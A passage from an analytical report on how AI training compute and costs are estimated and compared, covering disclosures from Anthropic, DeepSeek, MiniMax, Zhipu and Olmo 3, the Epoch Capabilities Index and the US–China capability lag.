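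The new version is internally consistent. Three months on 25,000 H100s in 16-bit gives 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 450 billion parameters at 60 training tokens per parameter gives 7.3 × 10²⁵. The old version was also internally consistent, and the comparison with prices seemed to confirm it. But a much smaller model also fits the prices if we assume lower utilisation, so agreement with the price was weak evidence for either version.

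The disclosure also does not show which assumptions were wrong. Nesov halved the assumed number of chips, but 50,000 H100s running in 16-bit for six weeks would produce the same total. The only certain change is to the upper limit on compute for most of the year's models, and Nesov had to guess that the Opus 4.x models were among them.

The reply also revises estimates for models that Anthropic's statement may not cover. Nesov had earlier put the largest Claude models of 2026, sold as Mythos and Fable, at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit. The reply uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit for Fable 5. The guess for a still larger model expected in 2027 fell from 6 × 10²⁷ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Each new figure is about a quarter of the earlier one, a reduction carried over from the smaller models without direct evidence about the larger ones.

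### What the disclosure leaves open

"Most" is weak evidence about the flagships, because the smaller Haiku and Sonnet models count towards the majority equally. The phrase about advancing the frontier means that at least some strong models were below 10²⁶ FLOP, but Anthropic didn't say which. Nesov thinks Mythos and Fable could well be above that threshold, Opus 5.5 is probably above it too, and Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below it. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so the statement covers it only if it shares a base model with one of the 2026 models.

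An upper bound is also imprecise. A model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP could have used 9 × 10²⁵ or 2 × 10²⁵, and an efficiency ratio would differ more than fourfold between the two. "Considerably less" suggests the lower part of the range but doesn't specify a figure. The total may also depend on what Anthropic counts. If a large Claude model helped to train a smaller one, Anthropic might or might not include a share of the larger model's compute in the smaller model's total.

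Anthropic is also a competitor describing its own product, and nobody outside the company has audited the figure. A low number makes its researchers look good, but McCandlish used it to argue for a threshold that would bring more Claude models under regulation, which gives Anthropic some reason not to understate its compute. The broad claim is consistent with Epoch's earlier view that the best models used less than about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it conflicts with Nesov's estimate and with the 10²⁷ FLOP that Sacks had mentioned. It doesn't refute Epoch's estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025.

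None of this applies to OpenAI or Google. If Anthropic is right that it trains more efficiently than its rivals, their models of similar capability took more compute than Claude did, but nobody has published how much more. An analyst can now write "probably under 10²⁶ FLOP" for a leading Claude model of 2026 and mark the figure as bounded, but has no bound for GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

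## What the totals include: final runs, reinforcement learning, experiments and dollars

Anthropic's bound of 10²⁶ FLOP covers the training of a released Claude model, including reinforcement learning. It probably doesn't cover earlier experiments or unreleased models. An analyst's choice of what to include can change a total by a factor of ten or more, and much of the public argument about DeepSeek's costs came from people including different things.

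### DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek multiplied the GPU hours for V3 by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Adapting the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

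DeepSeek reported its GPU hours but assumed an hourly price. It mostly runs its own data centres, so it probably never paid anyone this sum. At $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, the range Denain and Wu use for Chinese developers, the same hours would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. An outside calculation in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives 2.5 million GPU hours, close to DeepSeek's total, but a cost of only $2.9 million because it uses a lower hourly price.

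The agreement on hours is weaker evidence than it looks. The calculation estimates V3's token count by multiplying its total parameters by 20, a rule of thumb for training tokens per parameter. Using only the active parameters would have given 0.74 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the true number.

DeepSeek stated next to the figure that it covers only V3's official training run, not earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Many people repeated the figure without this statement. Interconnects wrote that the numbers in circulation were "not yet true". It later explained that it meant how the public interpreted them, and added DeepSeek's statement to the article.

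### SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip industry, estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them costs another $944 million. They believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 NVIDIA Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. All of these figures are inferred. DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, and the two companies use them for trading, serving customers, training and research.

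The $1.6 billion and the $5.576 million are compatible. V3's training occupied 2,048 chips for about 57 days, while the $1.6 billion buys 50,000 chips that will work for years. If the servers last four years and the $944 million covers running them for that time, each chip costs about $1.45 an hour to own and run. At that rate, V3's training comes to about $4 million, somewhat less than DeepSeek's own figure. Idle chips or a shorter working life would raise this estimate.

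Citing $1.6 billion as the cost of V3 therefore counts years of other work as part of one two-month run. But Patel and colleagues are right that DeepSeek spent far more than $5.576 million developing V3. Their example is the model's compressed form of attention, which took a team several months to develop and used GPU time that the table omits. They also note that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars to train while Anthropic was raising billions, so the same gap exists at American companies.

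### Three smaller headline figures

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 has an even lower published cost. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reported 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. According to its supplement, R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, creating fine-tuning data took 5,000 and R1 itself took 41,000.

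The $294,000 covers only post-training, which started from V3's finished base model. Including the base model brings the total to 2.93 million GPU hours, or about $5.9 million, which is 20 times as much. The $294,000 also excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips.

Press reports made the run look even smaller. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reported that R1 trained for 80 hours on 512 chips. Those 80 hours covered only the last stage, which would have cost $82,000. Training R1-Zero had already taken 198 hours on a cluster of the same size.

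The $4.6 million figure for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking has a much weaker basis. CNBC attributed it to a single unnamed source, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*. Lv (2025) reported in *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* that Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said it was "not an official number" and that the cost was hard to quantify because much of it was research and experiments.

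Nobody has said what the $4.6 million includes. It probably covers K2's pre-training and little else, though this is a guess based on one matching number. K2's pre-training took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the per-chip speed DeepSeek reached when training V3, that would take 2.4 million H800 hours and cost $4.8 million at $2 an hour.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) gives a cost only for M1's reinforcement learning, which took three weeks on 512 H800s that cost about $0.53 million to rent. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), which compares the cost of models for governments, lists this sum in the same column as V3's $5.576 million. It labels the sum as the reinforcement-learning stage, but a reader who missed the label would think that M1 cost a tenth as much as V3. M1's pre-training, including that of its base model, took about 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost roughly $8 million to $20 million at $2 per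 GPU-hour and 15% to 35% utilisation (inferred).

### A model with a fuller bill

The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, calculates its training costs differently. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. They count the cost of a cluster of 1,024 H100s for the entire period, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

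This total includes things that V3's apparently doesn't:

- Crashes and restarts. At the model's published speed, its main pre-training stage should have taken about 780,000 GPU hours. It took about 977,000, a quarter more (both inferred).
- Idle chips. For the first nine and a half days, the run used only half of the cluster.
- Discarded attempts. In fine-tuning, the team ran four versions with different settings side by side.
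- Evaluation. The team spent about half a day after fine-tuning on testing and merging versions.

If we count only the tokens processed in pre-training and assume the published speed, the total is about $1.6 million (inferred). The two accounting methods differ by a factor of 1.7 for the same model. Neither includes the research behind the model, which the team did mostly on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. If V3's pre-training had lost as much time as Olmo 3's, it would have cost $6.7 million instead of $5.3 million.

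### Why 6ND fails for reinforcement learning

The 6ND rule covers only learning from a text, which is just one part of the work in reinforcement learning. The supplement to Guo and colleagues' article describes DeepSeek's procedure:

1. The model writes several answers to each question.
2. An older copy of the model, called the reference, processes every answer, so that training can keep the new model from drifting too far from the old one. For some tasks a separate reward model also grades the answers.
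3. Ordinary programs check what they can, for example by running code that the model wrote.
4. The model processes the answers again and adjusts its parameters.

The usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter covers only the last step. Generating the token adds 2 to 4 FLOP and running the reference model adds 2, so each token takes about 10 to 12 FLOP per active parameter, not counting the reward model. Outsiders could correct for this if developers published how many tokens their models generated, but they rarely do.

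Generating answers token by token keeps chip utilisation low, and waiting lowers it further. A batch isn't finished until its longest answer is, and DeepSeek unloads each model from the chips' memory after its step to make room for the next one.

Outside estimates of reinforcement learning compute can be badly wrong. Early in 2025, Epoch AI estimated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which must be much too high. DeepSeek later disclosed that the training took 101,000 GPU hours. To do that much computation in that time, the chips would have had to run at 84% of their 8-bit peak, five times the utilisation of V3's pre-training.

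The likely reason is the number of answers per training step. Epoch assumed 65,536, whereas the supplement gives 512 for a smaller model that DeepSeek trained in a similar way. If R1-Zero also used 512, then 10,000 steps with answers of 4,000 tokens would produce about 20 billion tokens and require 6 to 9 × 10²¹ FLOP (inferred), little more than 1% of Epoch's figure.

On that count, the chips ran at about 2% of their 16-bit peak. That is less than half the 5% that Epoch had dismissed as unrealistic, and it falls within only the lower of Denain and Wu's two ranges.

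Epoch came closer on the cost, guessing about $1 million for all of R1's post-training, against the $294,000 that DeepSeek disclosed. It had overestimated both the number of operations and the speed of the chips, and these errors partly cancelled out. Epoch's total of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 appears to include the old estimate of operations. Without that estimate, R1 took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, barely more than V3.

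### How large reinforcement learning has become

Developers have published a few figures for the time they spend on post-training.

| Model | Post-training | Compared with pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (Dec 2024) | 5,000 GPU hours | 0.2% of GPU hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Jan 2025) | 147,000 GPU hours | 5.5% of GPU hours |
| MiniMax-M1 (June 2025) | 258,000 GPU hours, reinforcement learning only | 3% to 6% of GPU hours (inferred) |
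| Olmo 3 Think 32B (Nov 2025) | 9 days, with repeated trials | 19% of days |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (Dec 2025) | Not published | More than 10% of "cost" |

The last row comes from *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), in which DeepSeek argues that open models had fallen behind partly because their developers used too little compute for post-training. DeepSeek trained specialist models in six fields with reinforcement learning, used them to generate training data for a single model, and then trained that model with thousands more steps of reinforcement learning. All of this counts toward V3.2's training compute, although customers use only the final model.

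DeepSeek describes its total post-training budget as "exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost", which sets a lower limit but doesn't specify a unit. If DeepSeek meant GPU hours and was comparing with V3's original pre-training, post-training took at least 266,000 GPU hours, or $0.53 million at $2 an hour. At 1% to 20% utilisation, GPUs would perform 0.3% to 6% as many FLOP in those hours as in all of pre-training. If DeepSeek meant FLOP, post-training used at least 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP and probably took far more than a tenth as many GPU hours as pre-training.

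The 2026 disclosures don't clarify reinforcement learning's share of training compute. DeepSeek published no GPU hours for the specialist models it trained for V4, and Anthropic didn't say how much of its 10²⁶ FLOP bound is reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning used as many GPU hours as pre-training but ran at 5% utilisation instead of 35%, it would add only about 14% to pre-training compute.

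### What two stock-market listings revealed

MiniMax and Zhipu published their spending on research compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu used the listing documents to estimate how much of that spending went to final training runs rather than to experiments and other research.

The companies reported dollars or yuan, but most of the information about their models is in FLOP, so Denain and Wu converted one into the other:

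Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU hour

They assumed $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU hour and 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training and fine-tuning. For example, Zhipu's GLM-4.5 took 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train. That would cost $5.3 million at the lowest price and highest utilisation, $25 million at the highest price and lowest utilisation, and about $11 million at the middle of both ranges.

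To combine these uncertainties, they ran the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn prices and utilisation rates. Each time, they applied the same price and rate to every model, because they reasoned that both depend mostly on the market and the period. This widens the final range, because an extreme draw affects all the models at once. They also drew a model's FLOP from a range when its developer had published too little to calculate it.

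They also allowed one quarter between spending and release, so they compared Zhipu's spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with the models it released from October 2024 to September 2025. A model that took longer than a quarter to release would fall into the wrong period.

The OpenAI column comes from an earlier Epoch estimate for 2024.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute spending | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
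| Basis of that total | Inferred | Disclosed | Disclosed |
| Share for final training runs (inferred) | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final training runs in dollars (calculated) | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

At all three companies, at least three quarters of the money went to something other than the final runs. That seems fairly secure, because MiniMax's final runs would have to cost more than twice the central estimate to reach half of its spending. The exact percentages are much less certain. If MiniMax paid $1.50 an hour rather than the mid-range $2.12, the final runs' share of its spending would fall to 16%. Zhipu's disclosed total covers only fees to outside computing services, so any research on its own machines would put its true share below 12.3%.

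Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy what already works and skip some experiments. MiniMax's share fits that expectation, though it depends heavily on one non-language model. Zhipu's share does not fit.

### Hailuo, and why dollars aren't FLOP

MiniMax also makes the Hailuo video-generation models. It didn't publish enough about Hailuo 02 for a good estimate of its training cost, so Denain and Wu used a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They considered this reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue, but revenue is only a rough indicator of training costs.

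Without Hailuo, the final runs' share falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, close to Zhipu's. The 12.2% is too low because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's final training but couldn't remove the research behind it from the $141 million. If a third of the research spending went to video, the share for MiniMax's other models would be about 18%. The difference between MiniMax and Zhipu could therefore be real, or it could come from a wrong estimate for the video model Hailuo.

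The percentages are also shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP are probably quite different. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers fix bugs or prepare the next test. If, for example, Zhipu's final runs reached 25% utilisation and everything else 10%, the final runs would account for 12% of the money but 26% of the FLOP. Nobody has measured utilisation in these companies' experiments, so the actual shares of FLOP are unknown.

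### Moving the boundary

How the three companies compare depends greatly on which spending is included. The table shows OpenAI's spending divided by that of each Chinese company.

| What the comparison includes | OpenAI ÷ MiniMax | OpenAI ÷ Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs for both | 15 | 18 |
| All research compute for both | 35 | 23 |
| OpenAI's research compute, the Chinese company's final runs | 157 | 188 |
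| OpenAI's final runs, the Chinese company's research compute | 3.4 | 2.2 |

These ratios don't measure efficiency, because the companies' models differ in capability and the figures cover different periods. The first two rows are both valid, but they measure different things. The last two are meaningless, but people made the same mistake as in the third row when they compared V3's $5.576 million with the billions that American companies spend.

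A fairer comparison for V3 is another final training run at the same hourly price. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 hours, which would cost $62 million at $2 an hour, or 11 times as much as V3. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 hours, which would cost $4.2 million, less than V3. Final runs costing a few million dollars are therefore not unique to China. The lower cost doesn't show that OpenAI is more efficient, because gpt-oss-120b came out eight months after V3 and has far fewer active parameters.

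The same distinction applies to countries. A chart in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) shows the United States with 77% of total computing capacity and China with 12%. RAND argues that China can still match individual American models, because even American companies use only a fraction of their compute for any one training run. A shortage of chips would limit how many models a country can train, how many experiments it can run and how many customers it can serve. A small gap between two final runs is therefore weak evidence about the gap in research compute, and vice versa.

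To compare the efficiency of two models, an analyst has to count the same things for both. If one total includes post-training, the base model's pre-training or time lost to crashes, the other must include it too, and dollar figures must use the same price per GPU hour. The analyst must separately decide whether to count the compute of a stronger model that supplied training data, and apply that decision to both totals.

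Final training runs are usually the more practical boundary, because a developer's experiments contribute to several models and nobody can say how much of them belongs to each. But this boundary favours a developer that learned from its rivals' experiments. If an American model needed three times the final-run compute of an equally capable Chinese one, and the two companies divided their compute between final runs and other research as OpenAI and MiniMax divided their spending, the ratio for all research compute would be about 7. If the Chinese company's division matched Zhipu's instead, the ratio would be just under 4.

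Most published totals need adjustment before they can be compared. The 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek's V4-Pro covers only pre-training, while Anthropic's upper bound of 10²⁶ FLOP includes reinforcement learning. If V4-Pro's post-training took as many GPU hours as its pre-training, but at a seventh of the utilisation, its total would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This adjustment is small compared with the uncertainty about how far below 10²⁶ FLOP any particular Claude model is.

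## Measuring capability on a common scale

To compare the efficiency of two models, an analyst needs to know their training compute and either show that they are equally capable or measure the gap between them. Developers publish plenty of test scores, but the choice of tests can make a Chinese model appear several months closer to the US frontier or further from it.

### Why single benchmarks mislead

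A benchmark can only separate models whose ability is close to its difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI's first GPT model and the much stronger GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Similarly, o1 and o3 would both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, with the leading models crowded near the top score. Developers then move to harder tests, so models released a few years apart often have few useful scores in common.

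Developers also choose which results to publish. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it reported results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 (2026) notes that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic work, in which a model uses tools to complete a task in many steps. None tested long documents, and few tested mathematics. On FrontierMath, which wasn't on Moonshot's list, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

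Any single test favours some developers, even when it is chosen honestly, because developers train their models for different things. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than expected from their general capability, and worse on a benchmark that uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI puts models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

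score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score rises as capability passes that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
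|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

Epoch infers a model's capability from its benchmark scores. Suppose a new model scores 70% on both WeirdML and ARC-AGI. The WeirdML curve reaches 70% at an ECI of 156.0 and the ARC-AGI curve at 149.4, so no single capability fits both scores exactly. If the two tests are equally noisy, the ECI that minimizes the squared errors is about 150.6. This is much closer to the ARC-AGI figure because ARC-AGI scores rise faster with capability.

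Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Models scored on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to each other, so two models can get comparable scores even if they share no benchmarks. Ho and colleagues' original data set had 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, so it covered only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs (inferred).

The units are arbitrary. Adding ten points to every capability and difficulty score would leave the predictions unchanged, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index was launched, Epoch AI found that five points roughly matched a doubling of the METR time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in human working time.

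The ECI is useful for efficiency comparisons mainly because it is fitted only to benchmark scores, with no assumption about how capability relates to compute, release date or developer. An unusually efficient model can therefore get a high ECI despite a small training run, whereas inferring its compute from benchmark scores would hide its efficiency.

The main weakness is that one number can't fully describe a model, as Ho and colleagues accept. Their fit explained on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. A specialised model can get a low ECI and still be excellent in its own field. Developers may also report only their better results, so Epoch runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards.

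### The change to a Bayesian model

Until November 2026, Epoch fitted a single best set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes to the scores, and estimated the uncertainty by repeating the fit on 500 resampled versions of the data. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new model, which starts with a wide range of possible values for each quantity and calculates how probable each value is given the scores. The published ECI is the mean of the resulting distribution, with a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. The new model also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so noisier benchmarks count for less.

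The change makes it possible to calculate how likely one model is to be more capable than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The scores of models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about one point on average.

The new model can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objected to this in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The cut-off could matter because the curve is so flat near the top. On ARC-AGI, a model should reach 99.9% when it is 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, but 99.99% only at 44 points (inferred). Epoch limits the problem by including a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

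### The capability lag

Epoch AI reported in early 2026 that Chinese models since 2023 had reached a given score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) an average of seven months after US models. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

Models rarely have exactly the same score, so an analyst can usually only give a range for the lag. K3's ECI of 157.3, for example, lies between those of GPT-5.3 Codex, released 5.3 months earlier, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released 4.4 months earlier. The table gives the lags for other Chinese models, inferred in the same way from the scores that Epoch AI had published by 1 September 2026.

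| Model | Released | ECI | US frontier models just below and above | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 139.7 | o1-mini, o1 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | 146.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | 6.7 to 7.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 148.2 | o3-pro, GPT-5 | 5.7 to 7.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Apr 2026 | 151.0 | GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 to 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | 149.2 | o3-pro, GPT-5 | 8.5 to 10.4 |
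| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2 to 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 |

Each of these models except V4-Pro was the best Chinese model in the data when it came out. Their lag shrank by only a month or two during 2026.

The ranges in the table reflect only the gaps between releases. K3's score is also uncertain, with a 90% range of 154.7 to 159.7. Its lag would be more than seven months at the bottom of that range and less than four months at the top.

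The lag also depends on when it is measured. On 15 July 2026 the best Chinese model was still Qwen3.7-Max, which by then was seven to eight months behind. K3's release the next day cut the lag to about five months. Commentators tend to measure the lag just after a new Chinese model appears, when the lag is smallest.

According to a newer figure from Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or eight ECI points, since January 2026. This is a reasonable proxy for the Chinese lag because the strongest open-weight models have been Chinese, though it leaves out Alibaba's closed Max models.

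A four-month lag may understate the gap in capability. The US frontier rose by about 14 points a year from the first reasoning models in September 2024 to June 2026, and at that rate eight points would take seven months. But it rose faster from 155 in December 2025 to 174 in November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. At that rate, eight points take less than five months. A lag in months can therefore shrink even if the difference in capability stays the same.

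The lag is calculated from past results, so it doesn't show when Chinese models will reach today's US level. In July 2026, scaling01 forecast that Moonshot and Zhipu would each match Claude Mythos Preview eight to nine months after its April 2026 launch. The forecast assumes that each company keeps improving at its recent rate.

### Kimi K3 on two scales

The day after K3's announcement, scaling01 calculated the model's lag in two ways. One used the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and averages their results into a score from 0 to 100. The other used a preliminary ECI of 155.5, based on the first few results. Epoch's later score was higher but still between those of the same two US models.

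| | Artificial Analysis index | Preliminary ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Lag behind neighbouring US models | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Central estimate | 1.5 months | 5.3 months |
| Lag between fitted trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
| When the trend lines cross | Late 2027 | Never |

Some observers took the Artificial Analysis results at face value. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, whose report was titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

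The two scales differ less on K3 than the lags suggest. On Artificial Analysis, the lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months corresponds to the release dates of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, so K3 must have scored between them. On the ECI, K3 is almost level with Opus 4.8 (157.3 against 157.7). The scales differ mostly on OpenAI's spring models. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 above GPT-5.5 (released in April), while the ECI ranks K3 below both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Pro (released in March). If those models were better than K3, the US passed K3's level months before Opus 4.8 came out.

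The rankings most likely differ because the two indexes use different mixes of benchmarks. By scaling01's count, agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is strong at both. Artificial Analysis chooses its weights, whereas the ECI gives more weight to the tests that best separate the models. The preliminary ECI included K3's weak result on FrontierMath.

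Bounded scores mainly affect the trend lines. As a leader nears the maximum score on a test, it gains fewer points for the same improvement, so a follower appears to catch up. Stretching the scale to correct for this wouldn't change the order of the models, so it can't turn a lag of 1.5 months into one of five months. The limit on scores also doesn't explain all of the recent Chinese gains. When scaling01 stretched the Artificial Analysis scores, Moonshot and Zhipu still had higher peak rates of improvement than the American companies.

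Developers can also train towards the tests. Coding and agentic tasks suit reinforcement learning because a program can often check the result, and developers know which tests the popular indexes use. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models train towards the tests more aggressively. If so, even the ECI understates the lag. But scaling01 also lists innocent explanations for the fast Chinese progress since autumn 2025, including luck and the relative ease of repeating what others have already done.

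### Evaluations by outsiders

Private tests help with this problem because developers can't practise on questions they haven't seen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) included such tests in its evaluation of V4-Pro.

Britain's AI Security Institute found that V4-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV. For most of 2025, the institute had put the gap at six to ten months. DeepSeek estimated a lag of three to six months for V4-Pro, based on reasoning alone. The lag is longer on the ECI, at 8.5 to 10.4 months for V4-Pro and 6.9 to 8.3 months for GLM-5.2 (both inferred). So an independent evaluator doesn't necessarily find a longer lag than a public index. The institute may have tested skills at which these models are relatively good.

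### Computation at answering time

A model can score higher by using more computation on each answer. Reasoning models do this by writing out many intermediate steps before answering. Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B on the same day in July 2025, one that reasons at length and one that answers directly. The reasoning version scored 144.8 on the ECI and the other scored 139.0. DeepSeek's R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3, although both use the same base model and R1's extra training took only a few percent more GPU hours.

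Some of these gains come from reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to use the extra steps well. But the model needs the extra steps every time it answers, and training compute doesn't include them. For K3, lengthening a billion answers by 10,000 tokens each would take about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the middle estimate of its pre-training compute.

The ECI doesn't correct for this. Epoch gives a model one score across its reasoning settings, and Aigazine reports that Epoch uses the best result. In Epoch's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the same ECI whether it reasons for up to 59,000 tokens or not at all. A developer that lets its model reason for longer will therefore seem to have got more capability from its training run.

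Including OpenAI's Pro versions, which use more computation per answer than the standard ones, increases K3's estimated lag. Without them, the US models on either side of K3 would be GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and the lag would fall from 4.4–5.3 months to 2.8–4.4 months (inferred). However, scaling01 considers K3's reasoning less efficient than the US models', so a limit on answer length might increase its lag. A fair comparison would give K3 and the US models the same computation per answer, but the main indexes don't do this.

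### Unreleased models

The lag is normally based on release dates, but companies can hold back a finished model for months. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company launched Mythos Preview to a limited group on 7 April and released the related Fable 5 in June. Scaling01 estimates an ECI of 161 for Mythos Preview, well above K3's.

Counting Mythos Preview from February barely changes K3's lag on the ECI, which becomes 4.7 to 5.3 months, because OpenAI's public models reached K3's level at about the same time. On Artificial Analysis, the lag would grow from about 1.5 months to at least 4.7 (inferred) if Mythos Preview would have scored above K3 there, as Fable 5 did. The two scales would then roughly agree.

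A commenter made the same point about Kimi K2.6 in an online discussion, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*. The original post put the gap at under two months, but the commenter thought Mythos alone raised it to about six months. This assumes that Moonshot released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it, but outsiders don't know whether it did.

By December 2026 Anthropic had at least three newer unreleased models, dated August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's internal index. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, so the lag between the two countries' best internal models could be longer or shorter than the lag between their public models.

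### Pre-training loss as an alternative

Pre-training loss avoids several of these problems because it depends only on how well the base model predicts text, not on a choice of exam questions or on how long the model reasons. If the model gives the token that comes next a probability of one in four, its loss on that token is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. The model's loss is the average over many tokens, and lower is better. Some companies instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, or 4 in this example. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training.

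Companies kept these figures secret until late 2026. On 22 November, Pachocki published OpenAI's curve from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model, and proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss. Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's curve, which starts with Claude 1. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, see a remarkable acceleration in OpenAI's curve over the past year or so.

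The two curves can't show which company has the better base models. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, so only the shapes are comparable. Loss per token depends on both how predictable the text is and how the model splits it into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 2,000. If one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5, so the second model wrongly looks worse.

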